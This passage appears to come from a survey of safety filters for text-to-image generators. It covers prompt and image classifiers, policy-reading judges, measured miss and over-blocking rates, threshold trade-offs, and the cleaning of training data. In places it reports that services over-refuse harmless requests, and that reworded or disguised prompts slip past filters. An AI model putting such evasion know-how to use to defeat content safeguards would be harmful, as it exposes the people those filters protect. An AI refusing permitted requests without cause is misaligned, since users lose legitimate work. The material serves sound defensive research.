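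The extra layer also weights each word of the prompt by its relevance to the concept being compared, so it computes a separate prompt vector for every concept on the list. Different words get more weight for "murder" than for "nudity". This partly avoids the problem in the busy street example, where everything in the scene blends into one vector.

An operator can add a concept by encoding its name and storing the result, with no further training. Liu and colleagues tested this with 145 concepts absent from the layer's training data. The AUC was 0.944 for prompts that named these concepts outright, compared with 0.985 for concepts used in training. The filter still depends on the list including the right concepts. When the researchers kept only a random tenth of the list, accuracy on an external set of prompts fell from 79% to 55%, which is close to chance.

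### GuardT2I

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead turns the vectors back into words. It feeds the text encoder's output to a language model, which writes out in plain English what the generator has been asked to draw. It returned the prompt "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" unchanged, and when a prompt disguises an explicit request as nonsense, it tends to return the explicit request.

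The filter then checks the reconstruction for explicit terms using a list of 25 words, and a separate program measures how similar the reconstruction is to what the user typed. The teddy bear prompt scored 1.00 for similarity, while the disguised prompts printed in the paper scored between 0.01 and 0.37. A low score suggests that the generator interpreted the prompt differently from how it reads.

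The training needs no labels or examples of attacks. The team took 10 million captions from the web, ran each through the text encoder and trained the language model to recover the caption from the resulting vectors. They deliberately left the captions unfiltered, because a model trained without explicit captions would be unlikely to recover one.

The filter relies mainly on the similarity check, which detects disguised prompts rather than harmful ones. If someone openly asks for a fake news photograph of a politician, the reconstruction will match the prompt and contain no listed word, so the request passes. Yang and colleagues report a failure of this kind and propose adding the politician's name to the list. The check can also flag a harmless prompt, because an unusual technical term may be reconstructed incorrectly and look like an attempt at disguise. An advantage over most classifiers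 is that the operator can read the reconstruction to see why the filter flagged a prompt.

### SafeGuider

A text encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and in CLIP the vector at that position acts as a summary of everything before it. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) plotted these vectors and found that harmless prompts, reworded harmful prompts and prompts with injected symbols form separate clusters. Their filter uses a small three-layer network to convert this vector alone, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion, into a safety score between 0 and 1.

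The team assembled 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 reworded harmful prompts and 2,000 prompts with injected symbols, and trained the network on about 80% of them. Like the Stable Diffusion checker, SafeGuider relies on a single summary vector. It learned the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts from thousands of examples, whereas the checker measures the distance to a few named phrases. Unlike GuardT2I, it also needed known attacks for training. Qi and colleagues report that it remains effective against attacks from other collections, but some of those work on similar principles to the ones in its training data.

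When a prompt scores 0.5 or lower, SafeGuider tries deleting words to find a version that scores as safe and stays reasonably close to the original meaning, then generates a picture from that version. A user who phrased something carelessly gets a usable picture instead of a refusal, but may not realise that it was made from a different prompt.

Detectors of this kind depend on a particular text encoder, and newer generators often use different ones or several at once. FLUX.1 uses two. One is the same CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, so Qi and colleagues could reuse their trained network for it, but they had to retrain the network for the other. They also suggest running CLIP separately, just for the filter. This would let the same detector work with different generators, but it would analyze a representation that the generator itself may not use.

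### Reading the guidance signal

The newest of these designs waits until the picture has begun to form. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, call their method Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception, or CSTI. It makes use of the two passes of classifier-free guidance, one with the prompt and one with a blank prompt. CSTI looks inside the network partway through both and subtracts one set of internal values from the other:

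$$D_t = H_t^{\text{prompt}} - H_t^{\text{blank}}$$

*H* stands for the internal values and *t* for the denoising step. The remainder is the prompt's influence on the picture at step *t*. CSTI records this influence at steps 5, 10 and 15 out of 50.

The values are grouped into channels, each of which covers the whole grid. CSTI reduces every channel to its mean and its root mean square, which measures size regardless of sign. If a channel has the values 2, −2, 2 and −2 at four points, its mean is 0, the same as if every value were 0, but its root mean square is 2. The detector caught 94.5% of unsafe prompts at a false positive rate of 5% when it used both numbers, and 85.9% when it used only the mean.

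A linear classifier then turns these numbers into a risk score. Each combination of generator and concept needs its own classifier, trained on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones, none of them attack prompts. The published tests cover only nudity and violence, so an operator filtering twenty concepts would have to train twenty classifiers and check how many harmless requests they block in total.

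To set the threshold, the team scores another 200 harmless prompts and compares each new request with them:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{200 + 1}$$

where *k* is the number of those harmless prompts that scored at least as high as the new one. CSTI stops the request if *p* is 0.075 or less, which works out to *k* being 14 or fewer. If future harmless requests resemble the 200, this rule should wrongly stop at most about 7.5% of them. The guarantee weakens when users ask for things that sit closer to the forbidden concept, as a life-drawing teacher might.

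CSTI needs the two separate passes, so it would not work unchanged on a model with guidance distillation, such as FLUX.2 [dev]. The five generators Li and colleagues tested all run both passes.

### What the checks cost in time

The researchers timed their filters on different machines, so the figures below indicate only rough orders of magnitude.

| Filter | Time per prompt or picture | When it can stop a request |
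|---|---|---|
| Language model asked to classify the prompt | 0.383 s | Before generation |
| Latent Guard with 578 concepts | About 0.001 s | Before generation |
| SafeGuider, detector only | About 0.04 s | Before generation |
| GuardT2I | 0.059 s | In the first moments of generation |
| CSTI | Little extra, as both passes run anyway | After step 15 of 50 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.129 s | After the picture is finished |

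The SafeGuider figure comes from the timing table of Qi and colleagues, although their text gives a total four seconds higher. SafeGuider takes much longer when it also has to search for a safe version of the prompt. The full system added an average of about 12 seconds per prompt to a generation time of 65 seconds.

Yang and colleagues say that GuardT2I responds about 300 times faster than the Stable Diffusion checker. That is true for a blocked request, but the checker's time in this comparison includes the 17.8 seconds the generator took to make the picture. The checker itself takes only about twice as long as GuardT2I. For the great majority of users, whose requests are harmless, the picture has to be made anyway, and the difference is less than a tenth of a second. The time saved mostly benefits the operator, who avoids making pictures that nobody will see.

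CSTI falls between prompt filters and image filters. Stopping after step 15 reduced the time spent on a blocked request by 61% to 72%, depending on the generator. On Z-Image, the slowest of the five, a blocked request took 23.5 seconds instead of 62.4. A prompt filter would have saved nearly all of the 62.4 seconds, but it cannot take the developing image into account.

### Classifiers trained on pictures

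Researchers often use two trained image classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, both to filter pictures and to score experiments.

NudeNet is an object detector trained on pictures in which people had marked body parts. It reports each part it finds, with its location and a confidence score. Because it searches the picture region by region, it can find a nude figure on a distant billboard that a single score for the whole picture might miss, though the figure may still be too small to detect. The developer decides which findings count. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, for instance, counted only exposed genitals. Another developer could include bare breasts by changing one line of code, because the detector already reports them separately.

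Q16 covers a broader and vaguer range of content. It adds a small trained component to CLIP, and its training data came from a study in which people rated photographs from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* explains that the classifier learned to treat a picture as inappropriate if its average rating was below 2.5. The photographs included hardly any explicit nudity, so Q16 detects it poorly. Researchers usually run NudeNet as well and flag a picture if either classifier does.

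An average rating is a questionable basis for a safety rule because it can hide strong disapproval. If five people rate a picture 1 and five rate it 4, the average is 2.5 and the picture counts as acceptable, though half of the raters strongly disapproved. A service also wouldn't necessarily want to block every picture of something immoral. A photograph of a massacre in a history book may get a very low rating because viewers condemn the massacre. Q16 cannot make exceptions for such a picture because it was trained to predict general disapproval and has no explicit rules.

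### Judges that read a policy

A vision-language judge takes a picture and a written policy and decides whether the picture breaks the policy. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each into a vector, and a language model processes these vectors along with the words of the policy. The judge therefore uses hundreds of vectors, while the Stable Diffusion checker used one. It can also relate the parts of a picture to each other, which matters for the syringe beside the white powder or the words "yellow fever" on a hospital wall.

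LlavaGuard, released in 2024 by a team that shares several members with *Safe Latent Diffusion*, checks a picture against a policy with nine categories and returns a verdict, the category concerned and a short explanation. The team behind T2ISafety, the benchmark with 44 categories, trained ImageGuard on about 68,000 hand-labelled pictures and uses it to score the output of image generators. Google's ShieldGemma 2, from 2025, has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It takes one policy at a time and gives the probability that a picture violates it. Google trained it for sexually explicit content, violence and dangerous content. Meta's Llama Guard 4, also from 2025, has 12 billion parameters and answers "safe" or "unsafe", listing the categories violated if the answer is "unsafe". Meta designed it mainly to check conversations with chat models, including pictures that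 users upload, so checking the output of image generators is a secondary use.

These models are large for filters. The Stable Diffusion checker has about 0.29 billion parameters, so ShieldGemma 2 is roughly 14 times its size and Llama Guard 4 about 41 times. What the operator gets in return is mainly flexibility, and the reason is easiest to see in symbols. An ordinary classifier computes

$$y = f_\theta(x)$$

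where *x* is the picture, *y* the verdict and *θ* the weights. The policy exists only in the labels that people gave to the training pictures, and training has absorbed it into *θ*. To change the policy, a developer must label pictures again and retrain. A judge computes

$$y = f_\theta(x, \pi)$$

where *π* is the text of the policy. The operator can edit *π* and leave *θ* alone. A hospital could add a sentence that permits nudity in clinical photographs, and the textbook picture of a patient with a rash would then pass, while the same model with the original text went on blocking it for a children's app.

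This works only if the model uses the policy text. A model that saw the same policy throughout its training could learn to ignore it and judge the pictures alone, as an ordinary classifier does. To prevent this, LlavaGuard's developers repeated some unsafe pictures in the training set with a policy that allowed the category in question, and changed the correct answer to "safe". Because the picture was the same both times, the model could get both answers right only by reading the policy.

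Editing the policy text is also limited by the model's knowledge. A judge can apply a ban on a particular extremist emblem only if it can recognise the emblem or the policy describes it well enough. Changing a sentence also in effect creates a new filter, whose error rates nobody has measured yet.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge model can give its verdict immediately or first work through the policy in writing. Written reasoning suits the definition of functional visual harm in *FVH-Bench* because the model can check the definition's conditions one by one. A model that answers immediately might flag a receipt because it overlooked the word "SPECIMEN" across the middle.

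OpenAI described a system of this type when it launched image generation in GPT-4o in 2025. It had trained a reasoning model to work directly from human-written safety rules, and had used the model during development to find ambiguities in those rules. Later that year it released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that reasons from whatever policy a developer supplies. The model reads only text, so it can check prompts but not images. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate, and that reasoning takes more time and computing power.

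Reasoning about every picture takes a lot of computation, so an operator may run a lighter filter on all of them and send only the doubtful cases to the reasoning model. If the lighter filter finds nothing suspicious in a forged receipt, the reasoning model never receives it, even if it could have recognised the forgery.

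## What filters miss and what they wrongly block

Filters also miss pictures that are much easier to recognise than a forged receipt. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos compared three widely available image filters with human judgement to measure how many such pictures the filters miss.

### Three filters and eight people

The researchers started with captions of news photographs. They used a language model small enough for a home computer to rewrite each caption as a request for gore, sexual content, self-harm, hate speech or a harmful stereotype. They then generated pictures from the original and rewritten captions with five open-weight models and no separate filter. Three were standard releases: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 [dev]. The other two, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, are community fine-tunes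 of Stable Diffusion models, and their makers advertise that they can produce explicit pictures.

Eight people rated 1,500 of the pictures, 250 from the original captions and 250 from each kind of harmful request. Each picture received at least four ratings, and raters scored each kind of harm as absent, mild, moderate or extreme. The researchers averaged the scores and counted an average of mild or higher as unsafe.

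The raters agreed closely about gore (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85) and less about hate speech (0.61), on a scale where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. One picture that divided them showed a rally with British flags, which is hateful only if the viewer thinks the scene is meant to exclude somebody. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, so a more varied group might well have disagreed more.

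The unsafe rate in the table is the share of pictures from each kind of request in which the raters found that harm. The last three columns give each filter's precision and recall, as percentages, over all 1,500 pictures.

| | Agreement | Unsafe rate | OpenAI moderation | Amazon Rekognition | Google ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 0.85 | 89.2% | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 | 59.3 / 37.2 |
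| Sexual content | 0.85 | 47.6% | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 | 10.0 / 20.1 |
| Hate speech | 0.61 | 46.0% | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100 / 6.8 | 22.4 / 56.0 |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 43.6% | 5.2 / 8.2 | 0 / 0 | 9.9 / 31.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 34.5% | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 | 9.4 / 58.5 |

OpenAI's filter almost never flagged a non-sexual picture, but it missed most of the sexual ones. Its percentages correspond to catching 56 of the 184 pictures that the raters judged sexual and wrongly flagging one other. Rekognition caught 130 of the 184 and wrongly flagged 71 others. The operator of a children's app would probably prefer Rekognition because it misses fewer sexual pictures, while the operator of a site for illustrators would probably prefer OpenAI's filter because it wrongly blocks fewer pictures.

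On stereotypes, all three filters did no better than guessing. This is less surprising for OpenAI's filter and ShieldGemma 2, which have no category for stereotypes or hate speech. For these two, the researchers used the highest score in any category, in case the filter flagged the picture for another reason. A developer would be mistaken to assume that a general moderation service covers these harms.

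The filters also missed more unsafe pictures from some generators than from others. Among the pictures from sexual requests, human raters judged 66% of FLUX.1's and 54% of AbsoluteReality's unsafe. On the full collection of pictures, OpenAI's filter flagged 10.4% of FLUX.1's and 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's. Giakoumoglou and colleagues say the automated figures confirm that community models are more prone to explicit content, but their own raters found the highest share of unsafe pictures in FLUX.1, a standard release. The human figures come from only 50 pictures per model, and FLUX.1's pictures may have been more often suggestive than explicit. Even so, a filter with low recall is unreliable for ranking generators, since it may miss far more from one than from another.

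### A good ranking with a bad threshold

On self-harm, OpenAI's filter scored a near-perfect 0.95 on AUC, the ranking measure Liu and colleagues used for Latent Guard, but it caught only 14 of the 94 pictures (14.9%).

A filter can have a high AUC and low recall because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while recall depends on how many unsafe pictures score above a threshold. Suppose a filter gives five unsafe pictures the scores 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, and five safe ones 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The unsafe picture has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches only one of the five unsafe pictures. With a threshold of 0.28, it catches four and still flags no safe ones.

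Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 for every filter and category. An operator could set a lower one for self-harm and catch many more of the 94 self-harm pictures, but would lose some precision because safe pictures greatly outnumber unsafe ones. The filter's precision on self-harm averaged about 66% across the possible levels of recall, compared with 93.3% at the 0.5 threshold.

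A service that blocks pictures flagged in any category would also miss fewer self-harm pictures than the 14.9% recall suggests. Generators tended to depict self-harm as graphic violence, and OpenAI's filter flagged 46% to 73% of the pictures from self-harm requests as violent, depending on the generator. Borderline pictures explain only part of the misses. When the researchers counted "mild" pictures as safe, recall rose from 14.9% to 19.7% for self-harm and from 30.4% to 44.4% for sexual content.

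Changing the threshold cannot help the filters catch stereotypes. All three had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.49 on these images, slightly worse than chance, so any threshold that caught most of the harmful pictures would also block most of the harmless ones.

### Photographs and generated pictures

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that the filters did badly partly because their developers trained them mainly on real photographs. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, had tested this idea on an earlier generation of filters. They labelled about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, and compared filters by their F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

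$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score is low if either number is low. On the sexual pictures in the 2026 study, OpenAI's filter would score 0.46 and Rekognition 0.68.

For sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.833 on real pictures and 0.727 on generated ones, and NudeNet fell from 0.650 to 0.596. But MultiHeaded, a classifier trained only on generated pictures, improved from 0.692 to 0.815. A filter therefore does worse on pictures that differ from its training data, and generated pictures are not harder in themselves.

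Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the generated pictures the classifiers missed were in an artistic style or were grids of small images. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, they took real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised, applied an oil-painting style at increasing strengths, and rearranged them into grids. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger and the grids larger. The test used only 17 photographs, but it supports the explanation better than the F1 scores do, because the web and gallery pictures also differed in subject.

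GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision-language model, scored almost the same on both kinds of picture across all categories (0.712 and 0.707). Its weakness was hate imagery, where it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless pictures and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones. Its overall score also depended on how the instructions were worded, from 0.61 with a bare request to classify the picture as safe or unsafe to 0.71 with the best of three wordings.

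Training data has a similar effect on tools that detect whether a picture is AI-generated. In the 2026 study, the average score from one such detector, SPAI, fell from 87.6% on safe pictures to 79.9% on extreme ones. For a version trained further on social media pictures, some of them explicit, the average rose from 81.4% on safe pictures to 97.3% on extreme ones. The weakness matters because some harmful pictures could pass for photographs. The raters found 30.9% of FLUX.1's harmful pictures clearly realistic.

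### Art, bodies and illness

Qu and colleagues counted unsafe scenes as unsafe even in oil paintings, though they called this an open question. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), by contrast, treated all artistic nudity as safe in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*. Both studies evaluated NudeNet, so the same painted nude could count as an error in the first if NudeNet let it through and in the second if NudeNet blocked it.

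The art study tested three nudity classifiers on 143 contemporary works that online platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures. The table shows the share of each set that the classifiers flagged.

| | Art removed by platforms | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo) | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
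| Private Detector (Bumble) | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

The first column covers only works that platforms had already objected to, so it does not give an error rate for art in general. Private Detector flagged the fewest of these artworks, but it also let through more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards all nudity and no better at recognising art.

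Two of the three classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 showed almost no difference. Of the 81 works that all three flagged, 75 included a woman, though this partly reflects the collection, which has about four times as many female nudes as male.

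Complete image services make similar mistakes. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) sent 161 prompts about people who may face stigma to five commercial generators, which blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts. Four of the five blocked prompts for a breastfeeding baby, and four blocked prompts for a person with anorexia. At least one blocked a prompt for a person with severe acne, and at least one blocked a prompt for an obese person. All five blocked every prompt containing the word "nude", including one for visitors looking at a sculpture in a museum. Most blocked prompts for a pole dancer, but all five drew a mafia boss.

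Results for LGBTQ subjects were more mixed. All five services accepted prompts about gender transition and gender-nonconforming appearance, but three refused to depict a non-monogamous person. This is weak evidence either way, because the audit included only a handful of such prompts and did not repeat them with different starting noise.

Some uneven errors follow patterns that a developer wouldn't think to look for. The Stable Diffusion checker blocked about half of the harmless swimsuit pictures of Donald Trump, but none when the prompt instead named the actress Penélope Cruz, "a woman" or "a man". Rando and colleagues traced the error to CLIP, which places pictures of Trump close to one of the checker's forbidden phrases. A developer who tested the checker only for differences between men and women would have missed it.

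Refusal rates also vary by language and country. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts for China in simplified Chinese, 52% for Ukraine in Ukrainian, and under 17% for English-speaking countries. OpenAI's later GPT-Image refused less overall, and its refusals were spread across policing, immigration and politics.

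Current services still differ widely in how often they return no image. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,831 scene descriptions that leave out a detail people hold stereotypes about, such as the race of a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly ones about race, religion and profession, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for only 0.3%. Some of these images may have been missing for reasons other than a safety rule.

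### Harmless requests that look harmful

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of over-blocking. It has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, written by a language model to look risky. A typical example is a request for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. A second set contains 1,785 harmful prompts adapted from some of the harmless ones, so that the same system can be scored on both.

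In the table, a response counts as safe if the system refused or produced a picture that at least two of three vision-language models labeled harmless.

| | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, through the developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
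| DALL·E 3, on the web | 51.7% | 82.5% |

These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. Some of the refusals are also defensible, since the judges found harmful content in 5% to 11% of the results from the supposedly harmless prompts.

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation between the two was 0.898, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental tradeoff, but in their table, DALL·E 3, accessed through the developer interface, was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also refused fewer harmless prompts. A better filter can therefore improve both measures, whereas moving an existing filter's threshold improves one and worsens the other. A threshold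 change may explain the difference between the two versions of DALL·E 3, since Cheng and colleagues suspect that both used the same filters, with stricter rules on the public website.

A stricter system is not always safer, because it may refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. On illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and DALL·E 3 on the web also refused harmless prompts more often. In one pair of prompts, both systems refused a video-game scene about smuggling and accepted the realistic version.

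Designers can easily overlook that a filter blocks harmless prompts if they test it only on everyday ones. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* also reports tests of its CSTI detector on the OVERT benchmark. After being adapted with 200 of the benchmark's prompts, the detector still blocked some of the remaining harmless ones, particularly on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### An illustration with three billion images

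Even a filter with very low error rates makes many mistakes on a large service. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models. The other figures here are invented and do not describe OpenAI's filters. Suppose that each image comes from one request, that 1 request in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

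Three million requests then break the rules. The filter catches 2.85 million of them and misses 150,000. Of the other 2.997 billion requests, it wrongly blocks about 30 million. Its precision is

$$\frac{2.85}{2.85 + 29.97} \approx 0.087$$

so only about 9% of the blocked requests broke a rule. For half of them to be violations, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a tenth of what it was.

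A stricter threshold would reduce the misses, but the number of harmless requests blocked for each extra catch would grow. If recall rose to 99% and the false positive rate to 3%, the filter would catch another 120,000 violating requests a week and wrongly block another 60 million harmless ones, or 500 for each extra catch.

### Where the threshold should lie

Whether 500 wrongful blocks are too many depends on what the extra catch prevents. If *p* is the probability that a picture breaks the rules, *M* the harm of letting a violating picture through and *B* the harm of blocking an innocent one, then blocking does less expected harm when

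$$p > \frac{B}{B + M}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should block anything with more than a 1% chance of breaking the rules. Almost everyone would accept a threshold that low or lower for sexual images of children, but hardly anyone would for a car maker's logo, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category. The rule also requires scores that can be read as probabilities, and many can't. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters treat dialect, ran Latent Guard at its default threshold of 9.0131, which can't be interpreted without measuring the errors it produces.

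One argument for strict thresholds is that wrongly blocked requests and missed unsafe pictures usually affect different people. A user whose harmless request is blocked loses a little time and can rephrase it, while a missed picture may humiliate someone who never used the service. But rephrasing often changes what the user is asking for. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless OVERT prompts about illegal activities, the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 on the web fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the new prompts kept the original meaning.

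The case for lenient thresholds rests on who gets blocked as well as how many. In their audit of commercial generators, Riccio and colleagues argue that blocking images of childbirth, illness or large bodies reinforces the idea that these are shameful. They note that a Google image search returned thousands of results for every prompt they used. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a search engine finds existing pictures and a generator adds new ones. They also concede that generated portraits of people with an illness could spread stereotypes about what such people look like. Their objection to American companies setting these limits for users all over the world is more convincing, and they want the people affected to have a say.

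A filter's threshold applies only to what the filter examines. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested four image-editing systems on safe and unsafe pictures. A locally run version of Qwen refused no harmless edits and offered no protection. The Gemini and GPT systems refused some harmless edits, but carried out more than 75% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. For example, a request to brighten the background of an abusive image contains no unsafe words, so a stricter text threshold would do little to stop it and would wrongly refuse more harmless requests.

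## Removing unsafe material from training data

Filters make mistakes, and anyone who runs a model on a home computer can remove them. Cleaning the training data seems to avoid both problems. A model that has never seen a naked body should draw one badly whatever the prompt, and there is no separate filter to delete. In its 2022 account of preparing the data for DALL·E 2, OpenAI argued for removing too much rather than too little, because it is much easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget.

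The argument for removing unsafe images from training data assumes that developers can find them, that a model cannot generate kinds of images that were missing from its training data, and that nobody will later train it on unsafe images.

### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. It also trained classifiers to find pictures with graphic violence or sexual content in that data, starting with a written definition of each category and a few hundred labelled examples. It then had people label more pictures, chosen to correct the classifiers' mistakes.

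To reduce a classifier's false alarms, OpenAI set its threshold low enough to flag nearly every unsafe picture, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged pictures. Because this could not reveal the unsafe pictures the classifier missed, OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which unsafe pictures they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones.

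The final thresholds favoured recall over precision. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

OpenAI tested the effect of filtering by training two versions of GLIDE, its earlier model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent material, though OpenAI gave no figures. It also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew mostly men and the filtered version almost only men. The likely cause was uneven filtering, which had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the internet pictures showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations.

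OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture *x* came from the original dataset or the filtered one, showing it equal numbers from each, and set the weight to

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a collection of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs fall from 1/2 of the collection to 1/3. The classifier should therefore give a dog picture a 60% chance of coming from the original collection, which makes its weight 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation for a cat picture gives 0.75. Each remaining dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each remaining cat picture, which restores the original even split.

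Reweighting needs a fairly weak classifier, because one that learned exactly which pictures the filter removes would give every remaining picture the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which can recognise a broad subject but not the filter's precise boundary. With the new weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. However, reweighting cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

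### The audits of LAION-5B

Unlike OpenAI's dataset, LAION-5B was open to outside inspection. It is a public list of 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, and Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Audits of LAION-5B found hateful content, misogynistic stereotypes and demographic biases, according to *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported suspected child sexual abuse images in the dataset. Thiel compared hashes, short codes computed from image files, with those of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find further candidates. 404 Media reports that the study found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the non-profit behind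 the dataset, took it offline.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation and its Canadian counterpart supplied more than 16 million hashes, which let LAION find matches without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION calls this total an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound applies only to material its partners already knew about, since hash lists cannot identify images that nobody has reported.

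LAION also removed a much larger number of pictures that were only suspicious or adult. It removed 65 million in one version and 176 million, about 3% of the total, in a stricter one. Because so many were removed, someone with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new list without learning which links led to illegal images. LAION concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough, and urged others who build datasets from the web to get hash lists from child-protection organisations.

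Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and its critics

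Stability AI had tried to filter adult content out of LAION-5B a year before the Stanford report. It used LAION's own detector, which gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model". A model trained on both might combine them, so Stability AI chose to remove the adult content.

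The cut-off was 0.1, which excluded any image the detector scored as even slightly likely to be unsafe. Stability AI acknowledges in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that this "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Many users accused the company of censorship. One user quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Some also mistakenly blamed the filter when prompts that named a popular artist no longer worked as before, which Mostaque attributed to a new text encoder.

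Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks, with a looser filter. The *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* states that most of the additional training used a cut-off of 0.98, which excluded only images that the detector rated as almost certainly unsafe. LAION later used a cut-off of 0.45 to remove most adult images from its stricter dataset, so version 2.1 was probably trained on many images that LAION would have excluded.

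This matters because researchers often cite version 2.1 as evidence that filtering fails. *MACE* (2024) ran NudeNet on pictures generated from the I2P prompts and found 743 exposed body parts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 586 for version 2.1, which it calls "only a minor improvement". The total includes armpits, bellies and feet. Separating the counts gives a different impression:

| Body parts detected | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 | Change |
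|---|---|---|---|
| Genitals | 25 | 11 | −56% |
| Female breasts | 266 | 177 | −33% |
| Buttocks | 29 | 17 | −41% |
| Male chests, armpits, bellies and feet | 423 | 381 | −10% |
| Total | 743 | 586 | −21% |

Even a loosely filtered model produced noticeably less of what most policies forbid. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that version 2.0 could still generate nudity despite its stricter filter. Both works propose concept erasure as an alternative, which gave some reason to emphasise the weaknesses of filtering.

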